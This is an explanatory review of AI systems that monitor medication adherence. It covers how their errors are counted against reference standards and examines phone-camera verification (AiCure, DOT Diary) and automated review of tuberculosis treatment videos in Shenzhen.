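# AI monitoring of medication adherence: safety in health records, telehealth and remote care

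## What adherence monitoring measures and how its errors are counted

Medication adherence is the extent to which a person takes medicines as agreed with the prescriber. Doctors have doubted patients' accounts of it since Hippocrates, who warned around 400 BC that patients often lie about taking what the physician ordered (Chapman and Chan, 2025, *Medication nonadherence*). Clinics and drug trials have since tried pill counts, blood tests and bottles that log each opening. More recently, they have used artificial intelligence (AI) to judge from a phone video, a sensor signal or a pharmacy record whether a patient took a dose or will take the next one. The result may go into a medical chart, prompt a call from a nurse or influence the next prescription, so it matters how often it is wrong and in which direction.

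Adherence involves several behaviours, and a patient can manage one and fail at another. *A new taxonomy for describing and defining adherence to medications* (2012) divides it into initiation, implementation and discontinuation. Initiation is when the patient takes the first dose. Implementation is how closely the patient then follows the prescribed regimen. Discontinuation is when the patient stops, and researchers call the time from the first dose until then persistence. Over a year, a patient who skips every third pill and one who takes every pill for eight months and then quits both take two thirds of their doses, but the medical consequences can be quite different.

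Chapman and Chan estimate that roughly a fifth of patients never start a new treatment, 30–50% of those who start do not take it as prescribed, and 80–100% stop over long follow-up in some conditions. A device that logs doses over time can show skipped doses and when a patient stops, but it usually misses people who never start. Clinics usually hand out the app or electronic bottle with the medicine, so patients who never collect their prescription are not monitored.

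### From the pharmacy counter to the bloodstream

Each kind of adherence evidence records one step in a drug's path from the pharmacy to the patient's bloodstream, and whoever reads it has to infer the rest. The table below starts with the step furthest from the bloodstream and ends with the closest. It draws on *mHealth for Tuberculosis Treatment Adherence* (DiStefano and Schmidt, 2016) and *Digital adherence technologies for the management of tuberculosis therapy* (Subbaraman, de Mondesert and colleagues, 2018).

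| Evidence | Event it captures | How a missed dose can pass as taken | How a taken dose can pass as missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refill records | The pharmacy dispensed the medicine | The packet stays in a drawer | The patient has leftover stock |
| Self-report | The patient answered a question | Faulty memory, or a wish to please | The patient forgets a dose or misunderstood the instructions |
| Bottle or box opening | The lid opened at a certain time | The patient opens it and takes nothing | The patient removes several doses at once |
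| Phone call or text | The patient reported a dose | The patient calls without swallowing | No signal, or a phone shared with the family |
| Video | The patient appeared to swallow a pill | The patient feigns the swallow | The video never arrives, or is too dark to read |
| Ingestible sensor | A chip in the pill reached the stomach | The patient vomits the pill afterwards | The patch that receives the signal is off or faulty |
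| Drug level | Drug or its breakdown product is in blood or urine | The patient takes a dose just before the test | The test comes too late or is too insensitive |

DiStefano and Schmidt rank the tuberculosis technologies by how hard they are to fool. Urine tests and ingestible sensors come first, followed by video and directly observed therapy (DOT), in which a health worker watches the patient swallow each dose. Calls and bottle caps come last. The ranking assumes that the equipment works perfectly. It also leaves out an advantage of bottle caps, which log dates and times for months, whereas a blood sample covers a few days at most for many drugs. For implementation, Chapman and Chan think electronic monitors may be the closest to a gold standard, even though a cap cannot confirm that the patient swallowed the dose.

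Estimates of adherence can differ widely depending on how it is measured. VOICE was a trial of HIV-prevention drugs among 5,029 women in Uganda, Zimbabwe and South Africa. *Divergent adherence estimates with pharmacokinetic and behavioural measures* (van der Straten, Brown and colleagues, 2016) compared drug levels in blood with three cheaper measures in a sample of 314 women on active tablets. Blood levels indicated that 69% of the women had taken no tablets in the past week, but only 4% reported taking none in face-to-face interviews and 6% on a computer questionnaire. Counts of returned tablets classed 8% as non-adherent. A statistical model combining the three cheaper measures was barely better than chance at identifying non-adherent women. These were healthy women on a preventive drug, and people treating an illness may report more accurately. However, *Accuracy of Self-Report and Pill-Count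 Measures of Adherence* lists similar gaps in other studies, including a trial in which pill counts and self-report gave 93% adherence while drug tests suggested that half the participants were taking their pills.

### What stands in for the truth

Researchers test a monitoring system by comparing it with a second measure that they agree to treat as true, called the reference standard. Every published accuracy figure is a rate of agreement with that standard, so a poor standard can make a system look better or worse than it is.

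Drug tests are the reference standard that most directly measures the drug in the body, but they also make errors. The usual urine test for isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, can miss a dose taken more than 24 hours earlier and can still detect one taken more than 72 hours earlier, according to *The performance of digital technologies for measuring tuberculosis medication adherence*, a systematic review of 13 studies by Zary, Mohamed and colleagues (2024). In *Biochemical urine analysis of atorvastatin and rosuvastatin by LC-MS*, a laboratory urine test for these two common statins missed about one in ten volunteers who had taken the drug, and could establish non-adherence only when the gap between doses was a week or longer.

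Watching a patient swallow a pill gives stronger evidence that a single dose was taken, but it tests for only one kind of error. In two American studies of ingestible sensors, staff watched patients take their pills. The sensors registered at least 95% of the swallowed doses, but because there were no skipped doses, researchers could not check how often the sensors registered a dose that had not been taken.

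Studies usually check AI tools for video and photographs against a third kind of reference, a human reading of the same images. This is inexpensive and sensible if the aim is to replace the human reader, but if a patient feigns a swallow well enough to deceive both the reader and the software, the study counts the software's verdict as correct. Other studies use pill counts, which show how many pills left the bottle, or a clinical outcome such as the amount of HIV in the blood. The outcome is what patients ultimately care about, but it is somewhat different from adherence, since a resistant virus multiplies even in people who take every dose. Smith, Villanueva and colleagues (2022) compared the common adherence measures with that outcome in *Accuracy of measures for antiretroviral adherence in people living with HIV* and found that none was consistently good at detecting uncontrolled infection.

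A small study from Tanzania shows how much a monitor's apparent accuracy can depend on the reference standard. Thirty-seven tuberculosis patients kept their medicines in a digital pillbox, which logged at least 95% of doses for 30 of them. Pill counts classed 19 of those 30 as adherent, while a urine colour test for the drug rifampicin classed 8 as adherent. Zary and colleagues recalculated both comparisons from the published figures.

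### What AI adds, and the chain from signal to action

Pillboxes and electronic inhalers date from the 1990s and can log an opening without AI. Machine learning is used when the raw signal needs interpreting. In one Ugandan study that Zary and colleagues cover, the best of five neural networks correctly identified 95% of the videos in which staff saw a patient take the medicine, and 55% of those in which they did not. In *Objective Assessment of Medication Adherence Through Automated Pill Detection*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built software that counts the pills in a phone photograph and compares the count with the prescribed dose. On 60 staged pictures, it was right 92% of the time. It was checked against a person's count of the same visible pills, so this figure measures counting accuracy and doesn't show whether a patient swallowed the pills.

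Much of the research is about predicting non-adherence, which is a separate task from measuring it. Bashir, Salad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence approaches to predicting treatment non-adherence in chronic diseases*, contrast older monitoring, which looks back at missed doses, with models that estimate who will lapse next. Nine of the ten breast cancer studies in *Use of AI to Predict and Support Medication Adherence* developed such models. A nurse has no video or signal to inspect when checking a forecast, and can only wait to see whether the patient lapses. If the clinic intervenes in the meantime and the patient keeps taking the medicine, the forecast may have been a false alarm or the intervention may have worked.

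Software can also act on its own output. *Artificial intelligence-based approaches for monitoring medication adherence among cardiovascular disease patients* (Bebarta, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 studies. In one of them, which had 186 patients, an algorithm learned by trial and error which reminders to send. Adherence rose by 10.3%, measured by refill records, the least direct evidence in the table above. The measures of adherence varied too much across the 16 studies for Bebarta and colleagues to compare the results properly.

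All these systems work in four steps. The first is an observation, such as a lid opening, a video arriving or a refill date passing. The system then classifies the dose as "taken" or "missed", or calculates a risk score. The result goes into a research database, a monitoring dashboard or the patient's chart. Finally, a person or a program acts on it. Subbaraman and colleagues describe a Chinese pillbox study in which the last step followed a fixed rule. Patients who missed three to six doses according to the box got a weekly visit from a health worker, and those who missed seven or more moved to in-person DOT. Under such a rule, a patient who took out a week's pills every Sunday could be moved to in-person DOT without having missed a dose.

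Errors can occur at any of the four steps, but a validation study usually covers only the first two. A correct result can still be filed in the wrong chart or go unread. If someone phones the patient before changing anything, a wrong result does no harm.

### Counting the errors

In most of medicine a positive test means disease. Here "positive" means "dose taken", the convention Zary and colleagues use. The four possible results for a dose are these:

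| | Reference: taken | Reference: not taken |
|---|---|---|
| **System: taken** | *a*, correct | *b*, over-reporting |
| **System: missed** | *c*, under-reporting | *d*, correct |

Four measures follow from the table:

- Sensitivity = *a* / (*a* + *c*), the share of doses really taken that the system records as taken.
- Specificity = *d* / (*b* + *d*), the share of doses not taken that the system flags as missed.
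- Positive predictive value = *a* / (*a* + *b*), the share of "taken" verdicts that are right.
- Negative predictive value = *d* / (*c* + *d*), the share of "missed" verdicts that are right.

Some studies count non-adherence as the positive result. *Future directions for HIV service delivery research*, for instance, reports that adherence measures have low sensitivity for finding people who are not adherent, which would be low specificity under the convention used here. Anyone comparing two studies has to check which convention each uses first, because the same results can give a sensitivity of 90% under one and 70% under the other.

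Sensitivity and specificity start from what the patient did. A nurse looking at a dashboard starts from the other end, with a verdict, and needs to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on how many doses patients take in the first place. Suppose an invented system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and monitors 1,000 doses in each of three clinics:

| Doses really taken | Flagged as missed | Of these, really missed | Recorded as taken | Of these, not taken | Accuracy |
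|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 130 | 35 (27%) | 870 | 15 (2%) | 89% |
| 80% | 220 | 140 (64%) | 780 | 60 (8%) | 86% |
| 50% | 400 | 350 (88%) | 600 | 150 (25%) | 80% |

In the first clinic, patients took 950 doses and missed 50. The system wrongly flags 10% of the doses taken, which is 95, and correctly flags 70% of the doses missed, which is 35. The nurse therefore receives 130 flags, and nearly three in four of them are for doses the patient took. In the third clinic, most flags are right, but patients skipped 150 of the 600 doses that the system recorded as taken, and nobody will look at those records again.

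The last column shows accuracy, which tends to be the headline figure. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, (*a* + *d*) divided by the total, and in this example it is highest in the clinic where a flag is least trustworthy. When nearly every dose is taken, accuracy is almost the same as sensitivity. A program that recorded every dose as taken without observing anything would be 95% accurate in the first clinic, which is higher than the real system's accuracy there.

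Zary and colleagues include a real example of this, a study from Manila in which a call-in system tested on 103 people was 92% accurate. Two of the 103 had no sign of the drug in their urine, and the system classed both as adherent. It flagged six people as non-adherent, all of whom had taken their medicine. The specificity was therefore 0%, although an estimate based on only two non-adherent people is almost worthless.

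A test set with unusually many wrong doses can make a system's warnings look more reliable than they would be in practice. Liu and colleagues made half of their 60 pictures show the wrong number of pills, and 27 of the software's 29 warnings (93%) were right. If patients held the correct dose 95% of the time, and the software caught wrong doses and flagged correct ones at the same rates as in the test, about 42% of its warnings would be right.

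It also matters whether a study counts doses or people. Classifying people as adherent or not requires a cut-off, and moving it lowers one error rate while raising the other. Raising the cut-off for the Tanzanian pillbox from 95% of doses logged to every dose increased its specificity against pill counts from 15% to 69% and cut its sensitivity from 79% to 25%. Counting doses avoids the cut-off but can make a study look bigger than it is, because a thousand doses from ten patients mostly reflect those patients' habits. Of the five studies in the review that counted doses, one allowed for this in its main analysis.

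### How common missed doses are

Matching a real clinic to a row of the invented example is harder than the familiar statistics suggest. *Temporal Factors and Missed Doses of Tuberculosis Treatment* reports that 780 patients missed 23.9% of 70,200 scheduled doses, which is not far from the middle row. Slides by Vrijens, which draw on electronic monitoring of 16,907 people in 95 studies, report that about 15% of patients fail to dose as prescribed on any given day. People who join a study and know that a device is logging their doses probably adhere better than most patients.

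When non-adherence is counted by person rather than by dose, 30–50% is still the most widely cited range, and recent pooled estimates fall within it. *Prevalence and predictors of medication non adherence* reports 42.6% among people with several illnesses, and *Medication non-adherence and its associated factors among heart failure patients in Africa* reports 40.8% (confidence interval 27% to 55%). But *Improving medication adherence in type 2 diabetes* cites a meta-analysis of 328 studies with an average adherence of 79%, and in *Psychological factors associated with medication non-adherence after kidney transplant* the rates in individual studies range from 12.0% to 89.2%.

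Some of that spread is real variation between patients and drugs, but a good deal of it comes from differences in method. Many researchers call a patient adherent at 80% of doses or more, a threshold from early work on blood pressure drugs, but Chapman and Chan cite a review in which the cut-offs ranged from 46% to 92%. They suspect that 30–50% is too low, because few studies count people who never start and people who stop. Nearly every estimate also relies on one of the imperfect measures in the first table. A clinic therefore needs a base rate to judge how far to trust its monitoring system, but can get that rate only from another monitoring method.

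The base rate of nonadherence also changes during treatment. In one group of lung cancer patients that Chapman and Chan describe, people took an estimated 98% of their doses at the start, but nearly half had stopped around two months later. If a system with fixed sensitivity and specificity monitored those patients throughout, most of its alarms would be false in the first weeks and most would be true by the third month.

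## Phone-camera verification checked against blood levels: AiCure and DOT Diary

A phone camera can record a patient putting a pill in their mouth, and software can check the recording while the patient is still holding the phone. AiCure, a New York company, has supplied such an app to drug trials since at least 2012. Three studies have compared the app's record with drug levels in blood, a check that doesn't depend on anyone watching a video. AiCure staff co-wrote all three.

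### How the app reaches a verdict

At the scheduled time, an alarm sounds on the patient's phone. The patient opens the app, shows the pill to the front camera, puts it on their tongue and swallows. Facial recognition confirms the patient's identity, and other computer-vision software checks that the pill is the right one and that the patient swallows it. The app then logs the dose as taken, with the date and time, and sends the result to a dashboard for trial staff.

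A dose can also enter the record without video. Bain, Shafner and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Novel Artificial Intelligence Platform on Mobile Devices*, list six kinds of entry: a dose confirmed on camera, a dose the patient reports by pressing a button in the app, a dose the patient reports to the study coordinator by phone, a dose taken at the clinic, a missed dose and a skipped dose. Anyone reading a total from the dashboard therefore needs to know how many of the "taken" doses were confirmed on camera.

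Suspicious behaviour includes leaning out of the picture, tampering with the pill, bringing a hand to the mouth or turning the phone away. When the software flags a video, a human reviewer watches it, slowing it down or zooming in if necessary. In *Accuracy of machine learning-based prediction of medication adherence in clinical research*, Koesmahargyo, Abbas and colleagues (2020) define the reviewers' two grades of alert. A red alert means strong visual evidence that the patient deliberately did not take the dose. An orange alert means that the patient behaved suspiciously but the reviewer could not see them avoid the dose.

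In the version of AiCure that Bain and colleagues used between 2012 and 2014, people found suspicious behaviour by going through the videos themselves. In later versions, the software picks out videos for them. This saves a great deal of watching, but a mock swallow that the software accepts may never reach a reviewer. AiCure acknowledges in *Development and Validation of AI-driven Monitoring of Intentional Medication Non-adherence* that it is unclear whether remote video monitoring can detect a mock swallow. To address this, the company compared its algorithm with expert raters, who could be fooled by the same videos.

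### Faked doses in drug trials

AiCure's founders expected to find forgetful patients. Ed Ikeguchi, then the chief executive, told Proffitt (2020), in *A Deep Dive Into Protocol Adherence Within Clinical Trials*, that they also found people spitting pills into a glass of water, wedging them into a drinking straw or taking them back out of their mouths. Ikeguchi had seen thousands of such videos.

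AiCure gave data from 23 trials, mostly of psychiatric, neurological and neuromuscular drugs, to the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. The center's results appear in AiCure's *Using AI to Provide New Insights into Intentional Dose Non-Adherence*. Volunteers deliberately avoided taking 4% of the 257,672 doses. Of the 2,796 volunteers, 48% did this at least once, but only 5% avoided more than a third of their doses. People who faked their first dose went on to avoid 26% of their doses on average, compared with about 4% for everyone else.

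These figures depend on what the software and reviewers could see. The true rate would be higher if some participants faked doses well enough to escape detection. It could also be lower. Proffitt reports that the count included some doses where part of the evidence was missing and the participant had acted suspiciously, and a few of those participants may have swallowed the pill.

Detection was also of limited use because trial sites often failed to act on it. Ikeguchi told Proffitt that not many sites responded to alerts and that some were almost insulted by the idea that a patient they knew would spit out a pill. *INSIGHTS TO ACTION*, a poster by Gross, Cummings and colleagues at AiCure, also describes many sites as ineffective or inconsistent in following up. AiCure responded by monitoring the sites as well as the patients, and prompting site staff when a patient needed a call. The poster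 compares 25 trials from before this change with 13 from after it, with 7,967 participants in all, and reports higher adherence and fewer missed doses after the change. The two sets of trials may have differed in other ways, and the overall adherence rate included doses that patients reported themselves.

### Two small studies from 2017

Bain and colleagues, from the drug company AbbVie, AiCure and elsewhere, tested the app in a trial of ABT-126, an experimental drug for cognitive problems in schizophrenia. Ten American sites let participants choose between the app and a lighter form of DOT, in which someone was supposed to watch at least three doses a week. Fifty-three people used the app and 22 chose DOT.

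Among people on the active drug, 89.7% of blood samples in the app group contained a measurable amount of it, compared with 71.9% in the observed group. The difference of 17.9 percentage points has a confidence interval from −2 to 37.7, so it could be due to chance. It could also reflect how people ended up in each group, since 17 of the 22 observed participants had either started the trial before the app was available or already had someone watching their doses in a care home. Staff also did not always watch doses as often as planned.

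A less prominent result matters more for judging the app's accuracy. Participants' adherence as measured by the app correlated only weakly with their adherence as measured by blood levels (r = 0.33, with a confidence interval that includes zero). Bain and colleagues offer some reasonable explanations. Nine people had given blood samples before they began using the app. The app could log up to 540 capsules per person, while each person gave at most nine blood samples. A sample passed if it contained any measurable drug, so someone could skip doses and still look adherent.

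The human reviewers' flags did somewhat better. The reviewers marked 19 of the 53 app users as suspicious. Among those with usable blood results, the ten flagged participants had the drug in 78.9% of their samples and the 18 unflagged ones in 95.7%. The flags seem to have identified people who took the drug less consistently, although with only ten flagged participants it is hard to say how reliably.

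The other early study, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Reduce the Risk of Nonadherence in Patients* (Labovitz, Shafner and colleagues, 2017), was a randomised trial of 28 people who had recently had a stroke and were taking anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots. Routine laboratory tests do not reliably reveal missed doses of the newer anticoagulants, so patients can lose protection without anyone noticing. After 12 weeks, drug levels were adequate in all 15 of the monitored patients tested and in 6 of 12 unmonitored ones. If monitoring had made no difference, all six low results would fall in the unmonitored group by chance only about three times in a thousand.

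Pill counts barely showed this. The review *Smartphone Apps for Managing Antithrombotic Therapy* reports that adherence by pill count was 97.2% with the app and 90.6% without it.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from using the app together with staff follow-up. The trial's registry entry, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Measure and Optimize Adherence in Patients*, describes a plan for the study coordinator or AiCure's team to contact anyone who missed a dose, took a wrong one or triggered a flag. AiCure also sponsored the trial. Because every monitored patient had adequate drug levels, the study could not test whether the app would have noticed a patient whose levels were too low.

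Fogel and Kvedar (2018), in *Artificial intelligence powers digital medicine*, wanted larger studies to see whether the improvement would last. *Digital interventions in medication adherence*, a review from October 2025, still cites the same two studies and also calls for larger samples.

### DOT Diary: the app against dried blood

The most detailed check comes from DOT Diary, a version of the app for people taking pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a pill that protects HIV-negative people from infection. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Automated Directly Observed Therapy for Measurement and Support* (Buchbinder, Siegler and colleagues, 2022) enrolled 100 men aged 18 to 35 who had sex with men, in San Francisco and Atlanta. The trial randomly assigned 66 to the app and 34 to standard care and followed both groups for 24 weeks. Every man received a daily pill containing tenofovir and emtricitabine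 and had a visit with counselling every six weeks.

At each of the four follow-up visits, staff collected a few drops of blood on a card, and a laboratory measured two substances that the body makes from the pill. Tenofovir diphosphate stays in red blood cells long enough to reflect pill-taking over several weeks, while emtricitabine triphosphate disappears within days. The researchers compared whether the app had recorded at least four doses a week over the previous six weeks with whether the blood contained at least 700 femtomoles of tenofovir diphosphate per punch, a level associated with high protection in men who have sex with men.

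| | Blood: protective level | Blood: below it |
|---|---|---|
| **App: four or more doses a week** | 143 | 20 |
| **App: fewer than four** | 11 | 37 |
| **Total** | 154 | 57 |

The app and the blood levels agreed on 180 of the 211 samples, or 85.3%. Because most men were taking their pills, much of that agreement would be expected by chance. The kappa statistic corrects for this by measuring the share of the possible improvement over chance. Chance alone would give 62.5% agreement here, so kappa is (85.3 − 62.5) / (100 − 62.5) = 0.61, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement.

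The app had recorded adequate use for 143 of the 154 blood samples with a protective drug level (93%), but also for 20 of the 57 samples with a lower level (35%). This gives a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 65% for six-week periods, rather than for single doses. Each man could contribute up to four samples, so the 20 errors may come from a few men.

The app's home screen showed each man an estimate of how well protected he was from HIV, based on the doses the app had recorded. A man with one of those 20 results could have read that he was well protected when his blood level suggested otherwise. Nobody in the study acquired HIV.

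Agreement was higher for the short-lived marker, at 91.0% (kappa 0.66), but the paper's text and table are inconsistent on the direction of the errors. According to the text, the app recorded a dose but the blood showed no drug in 12 of the 19 disagreements. The table lists 7 such cases and 12 in which the blood showed the drug but the app recorded no dose. This discrepancy doesn't affect agreement or kappa, but it changes the rate of over-reporting, so the long-lived marker is the safer guide to that rate.

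### Why the app and the blood disagreed

Faking is only one possible reason for the 20 cases. Self-reported doses, which DOT Diary counted as taken, explain little. The median participant used the self-report button for a single dose, and the results barely changed when Buchbinder and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the doses the software had verified.

The blood test is a more plausible explanation. People metabolise the drug and replace their red blood cells at different rates, so two men taking the same dose can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. Buchbinder and colleagues cite a study in which staff watched participants take PrEP, and drug levels were still 14% lower in Black participants than in white ones. More than a quarter of the men assigned to the app were Black.

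Timing could also play a part. A man who took a pill every day for four weeks and then stopped for two would average 4.7 doses a week in the app, while the drug level in his blood would be falling. Both measurements would be correct, but the app's average would cover all six weeks, while the blood level would depend more on recent doses.

Some of the 20 may still have pretended to swallow. Buchbinder and colleagues do not report how many red alerts staff received, so it is hard to judge how much faking the system caught, let alone how much it missed.

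The 11 errors in the other direction occurred because men took pills without opening the app. Seventy percent of those asked at the end had done so at least once. The most common reason was not having their phone with them, followed by forgetting to use the app and having a flat battery. Some were in a public place, and 22% of those who had skipped the app did not want to be seen using it.

The app's under-reporting increased as the trial went on. The average number of pills recorded fell from 5.8 a week in the first six weeks to 4.1 in the last six, yet the men's drug levels did not decline. A nurse who relied on the app would have wrongly concluded that their adherence was slipping badly. Designers of these systems usually worry about over-reporting instead.

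### No effect on pill-taking

The trial also tested whether using the app made men take more pills, and found no sign that it did. Men in the app group were 1.02 times as likely as the others to have a protective drug level, with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.36. That range includes both a worthwhile benefit and a moderate harm. Still, 70% of the men said the app made them more likely to take PrEP daily.

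Buchbinder and colleagues suggest that the comparison group had too much help. To separate the app's effect from that of the payments, they paid men in both groups $0.50 a day, one group for using DOT Diary and the other for using any health app they liked, such as a step counter. Both groups also got counselling and a visit every six weeks. About 90% of men in each group had some drug in their blood throughout, which left limited room for improvement. These are fair points, though they would also apply to a clinic that already supports its patients well.

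In the stroke trial, the comparison group had no daily monitoring and half had low drug levels, while staff called patients in the app group who lapsed. DOT Diary's staff could also send messages about missed doses, but the men in its comparison group were already taking their medication fairly consistently.

### Forecasts built on the app's own record

Koesmahargyo and colleagues, all at AiCure, trained a model to predict whether a patient will fall below 80% adherence, using data from 4,182 people who had used the app in trials between 2012 and 2019. The model combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Its inputs include past adherence, the patient's illness, how long after the alarm they took the dose, how long they spent taking it and how often staff had contacted them.

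| Forecast | AUC | Adherent people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the trial, from the first week | 0.80 | 25% |
| Rest of the trial, from the first two weeks | 0.83 | 18% |
| Next week, from the previous week | 0.87 | 16% |
| Next day, from the previous week | 0.87 | 17% |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who lapses than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5. Past adherence was the strongest predictor in every version, so a simple rule based on last week's doses might do nearly as well.

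The model identified 82% of the lapses in the next-week test. Suppose a clinic used it on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 were about to lapse. It would flag 82 of them and 144 patients who were not about to lapse, so about 36% of its warnings would be correct. That may be good enough for sending a friendly text message. Koesmahargyo and colleagues also have a more consequential use in mind, helping trials decide whom to remove after the first week or two.

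A more basic problem is that the model was trained and tested on the app's own records, and nobody checked its forecasts against drug levels. When calculating adherence, the researchers also subtracted every dose with a red or orange alert, although an orange alert means by definition that nobody saw the patient avoid the dose. Patients who take their pills without using the app also count as non-adherent. In DOT Diary, the average share of daily doses that men recorded fell from 83% to 59%, below the model's 80% threshold, but their average drug level did not fall. A model trained on records like these may partly be predicting who will get tired of using the app.

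### From paid volunteers to patients

In *Pioneers in Verified Medical Adherence*, AiCure now presents its software as a tool for healthcare providers as well as drug companies. The company has also moved into programmes for obesity, diabetes and heart disease, according to *The AI Company Transforming Medication Adherence And Weight Loss*. But nearly all the evidence comes from people who agreed to join a study.

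Faking may well be less common in ordinary care. Some trial volunteers want the payment more than the experimental drug, and they have to look adherent to stay enrolled. A patient with a prescription usually has no such reason to fake a dose. But that could change if an insurer or a clinic made treatment conditional on the app's results, and patients with side effects or doubts about a drug may fake doses to avoid disappointing their doctor.

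Ordinary missed doses are probably more common outside trials, so a good result from the app would be less reliable there. In DOT Diary, 12% of the periods the app classed as adequate had a low drug level. If only half of all periods were truly adequate and the app's error rates stayed the same, that share would rise to about 27%.

Use of the app is also likely to fall faster. The men in DOT Diary were paid for each day they used the app and saw staff every six weeks, but their use still declined between visits. Buchbinder and colleagues expect the problem to be worse where visits are further apart. In the schizophrenia study, taking the daily dose of three capsules on camera took about three minutes, which is a lot to ask every day of someone who takes several medicines for life.

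The people are different too. DOT Diary required English and a compatible smartphone, and 74% of its participants had already used an app to track their health. Older patients with many prescriptions may find the app much harder to use. Apart from the schizophrenia trial, research on phone cameras has largely left out people with cognitive impairment. UC Davis Health's *Clinical trial tests AI-assisted medication device for older adults with memory loss* (2026) announces a study of a different home device in this group. AiCure says on its website that it has built diversity into its software to eliminate bias. Race was unknown for 82% of participants in the data behind its prediction model, so those data could not show whether errors were more common for some racial groups than for others.

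A change of background can make image software less accurate. Liu and colleagues took the 60 staged photographs for their pill counter at home, in an office, in a restaurant and outdoors. The counter combines two programs that look for pills with a third that traces their outlines, then removes duplicates and shapes that don't look like pills. One of the pill-finding programs, used alone, was right on 73% of images in a public test set but only 18% of the staged photographs. The other fell from 77% to 60%. The combined system still reached 92%, but the public test results did little to predict how differently its parts would perform in a new setting. A counter like this could be useful alongside a swallowing check because it can detect a double dose in the patient's hand.

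*Medication Adherence Isn’t a Patient Problem; It's a Data Problem* sets out AiCure's longer-term plan to supply adherence data to other companies' analytics and dashboards. Recipients will need more than an adherence percentage, because a nurse can ask the patient the right question only if the system distinguishes between doses seen on camera, doses the patient reported and days when the patient never opened the app.

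## Automated review of tuberculosis treatment videos in Shenzhen

Tuberculosis treatment requires daily pills for at least four to six months, and patients who stop early can relapse, infect others or develop drug-resistant disease. Directly observed therapy (DOT) aims to prevent this, but nearly every dose requires a trip to a clinic or a visit from a health worker. With video-observed therapy (VOT), patients film themselves taking the pills, and a health worker usually watches the recording later. Since late 2023, a program called VARP (video automatic review program) has done the first review of these videos in Nanshan, a wealthy district of Shenzhen in southern China. Its developers compared it with the health workers who used to review the videos and found that the workers had approved every one.

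### VOT with people watching

Two randomised trials suggest that observers see many more doses taken with video-observed treatment (VOT) than with directly observed treatment (DOT). Story, Aldridge and colleagues (2019), in *Smartphone-enabled video-observed versus directly observed treatment for tuberculosis*, assigned 226 patients at 22 English clinics to VOT or DOT. More than half had a history of homelessness, prison, drug use, alcohol problems or mental illness. Over the first two months, 70% of the VOT group completed at least 80% of their scheduled observations, compared with 31% of the DOT group.

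Much of that gap arose because about half the DOT patients did not complete a week of observation. Among patients who completed a week, the figures were 77% for VOT and 63% for DOT. The 77% includes clips that staff received but could not play because of a software bug, which Story and colleagues counted as doses taken. Without those clips it drops to 67%, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. Sputum cultures and treatment completion did not differ significantly between the groups, but the trial was too small to settle whether VOT affects them.

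*Effectiveness of a Mobile Health Intervention (DOT Selfie) in Increasing Treatment Adherence* (Sekandi, Buregyeya and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger difference among 142 patients followed for six months in Kampala. In the video group, 79% had at least 80% of their doses observed, compared with 10% in usual care. But staff measured this differently in the two groups, watching videos from one and relying mainly on patients in the other to report whether someone had watched them take their doses. The COVID-19 pandemic also disrupted usual care. More of the video group completed treatment (67 of 71 patients, against 61 of 71). The paper gives a p-value of 0.04 for this difference, but a standard chi-square test on the same counts gives about 0.09.

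Neither trial checked how often staff judged the videos correctly. Both also needed staff time to watch the videos, which in England took 3.2 minutes per dose, or about nine hours per patient over six months of daily treatment. That is far less than the 15 minutes per dose for DOT at a clinic, but still a lot for a clinic with many patients and few nurses.

### A first attempt in Uganda

Sekandi, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence to the Monitoring of Medication Adherence for Tuberculosis*, tried to use software to review treatment videos. They started with 861 videos from 51 patients in Kampala. Three annotators discarded 364 that were ambiguous (157), too dark or missing the patient's face (152), or damaged (55). That left 497 clear videos on which all three annotators agreed, 405 showing a patient taking the medicine and 92 not. A clinic using the software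 would also have to handle videos like those the annotators discarded.

The researchers then picked by hand the frames that best showed what the patient was doing. Neural networks already trained on large collections of general images and videos turned these frames into lists of numbers, and a simpler program learned to sort the lists into "taken" and "not taken". All four networks recognised more than 92% of the videos with a dose, but their specificity was only 43.5% to 55.4%, so even the best network accepted almost half the videos without a dose. Those videos were easy to judge because they were well lit and showed the patient's face and no pills.

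Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the best network's specificity from 43% to 67% but lowered its sensitivity from 97% to 89%. Videos of the same patient could appear in both the training and the test data, so the software may have performed better than it would on new patients. Sekandi and colleagues acknowledge this and planned to separate the data by patient in future work.

The University of Georgia's *Artificial intelligence could reduce barriers to TB care* described the results more favorably, putting the best model's accuracy at 85% and calling this comparable to a human reviewer. The 85% seems to be the model's AUC of 0.85, which is not the same as accuracy. Approving all 497 videos without watching them would have given an accuracy of 81%. The study also did not test a human reviewer.

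### How VARP judges a video

Nanshan's tuberculosis clinic had run a video-observed therapy (VOT) app for years and had stored about 300,000 recordings. In *An Artificial Intelligence Supervision Program to Improve Video-Observed Therapy for Managing Tuberculosis*, Guo, Bai and colleagues (2026) randomly selected 8,000 of these recordings, from 1,384 patients, to develop VARP.

The clinic asks patients to show the pills on camera, put them all in their mouth, and swallow. Two tuberculosis specialists labelled each video "medication proved" if they clearly saw all three actions, and "medication unproved" if any was missing. A patient whose dose is unproved may still have taken it, for example by swallowing the pills just after the recording stopped.

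VARP makes two checks. The first detects pills in individual frames and classifies them as tuberculosis drugs, other medicines or a mixture. A video passes this check if tuberculosis drugs are present, alone or with other medicines.

The second check is whether the patient takes the medicine. VARP samples 32 frames from the video. One network analyses the colour images, and another analyses the patient's posture using 17 points on the body, located by a separate program. The standard set of points includes the nose, elbows and wrists but nothing on the lips or throat, so posture can show a hand reaching the mouth but reveals little about swallowing. VARP combines the two analyses into a single result for whether the patient put the pills in their mouth and swallowed them.

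A video has to pass both a pill check and an action check. On 2,219 test videos from patients who were not in the training data, the pill check alone had a specificity of 83.8% and the action check alone 84.2%. Together they had a specificity of 90.9% and a sensitivity of 87.3%.

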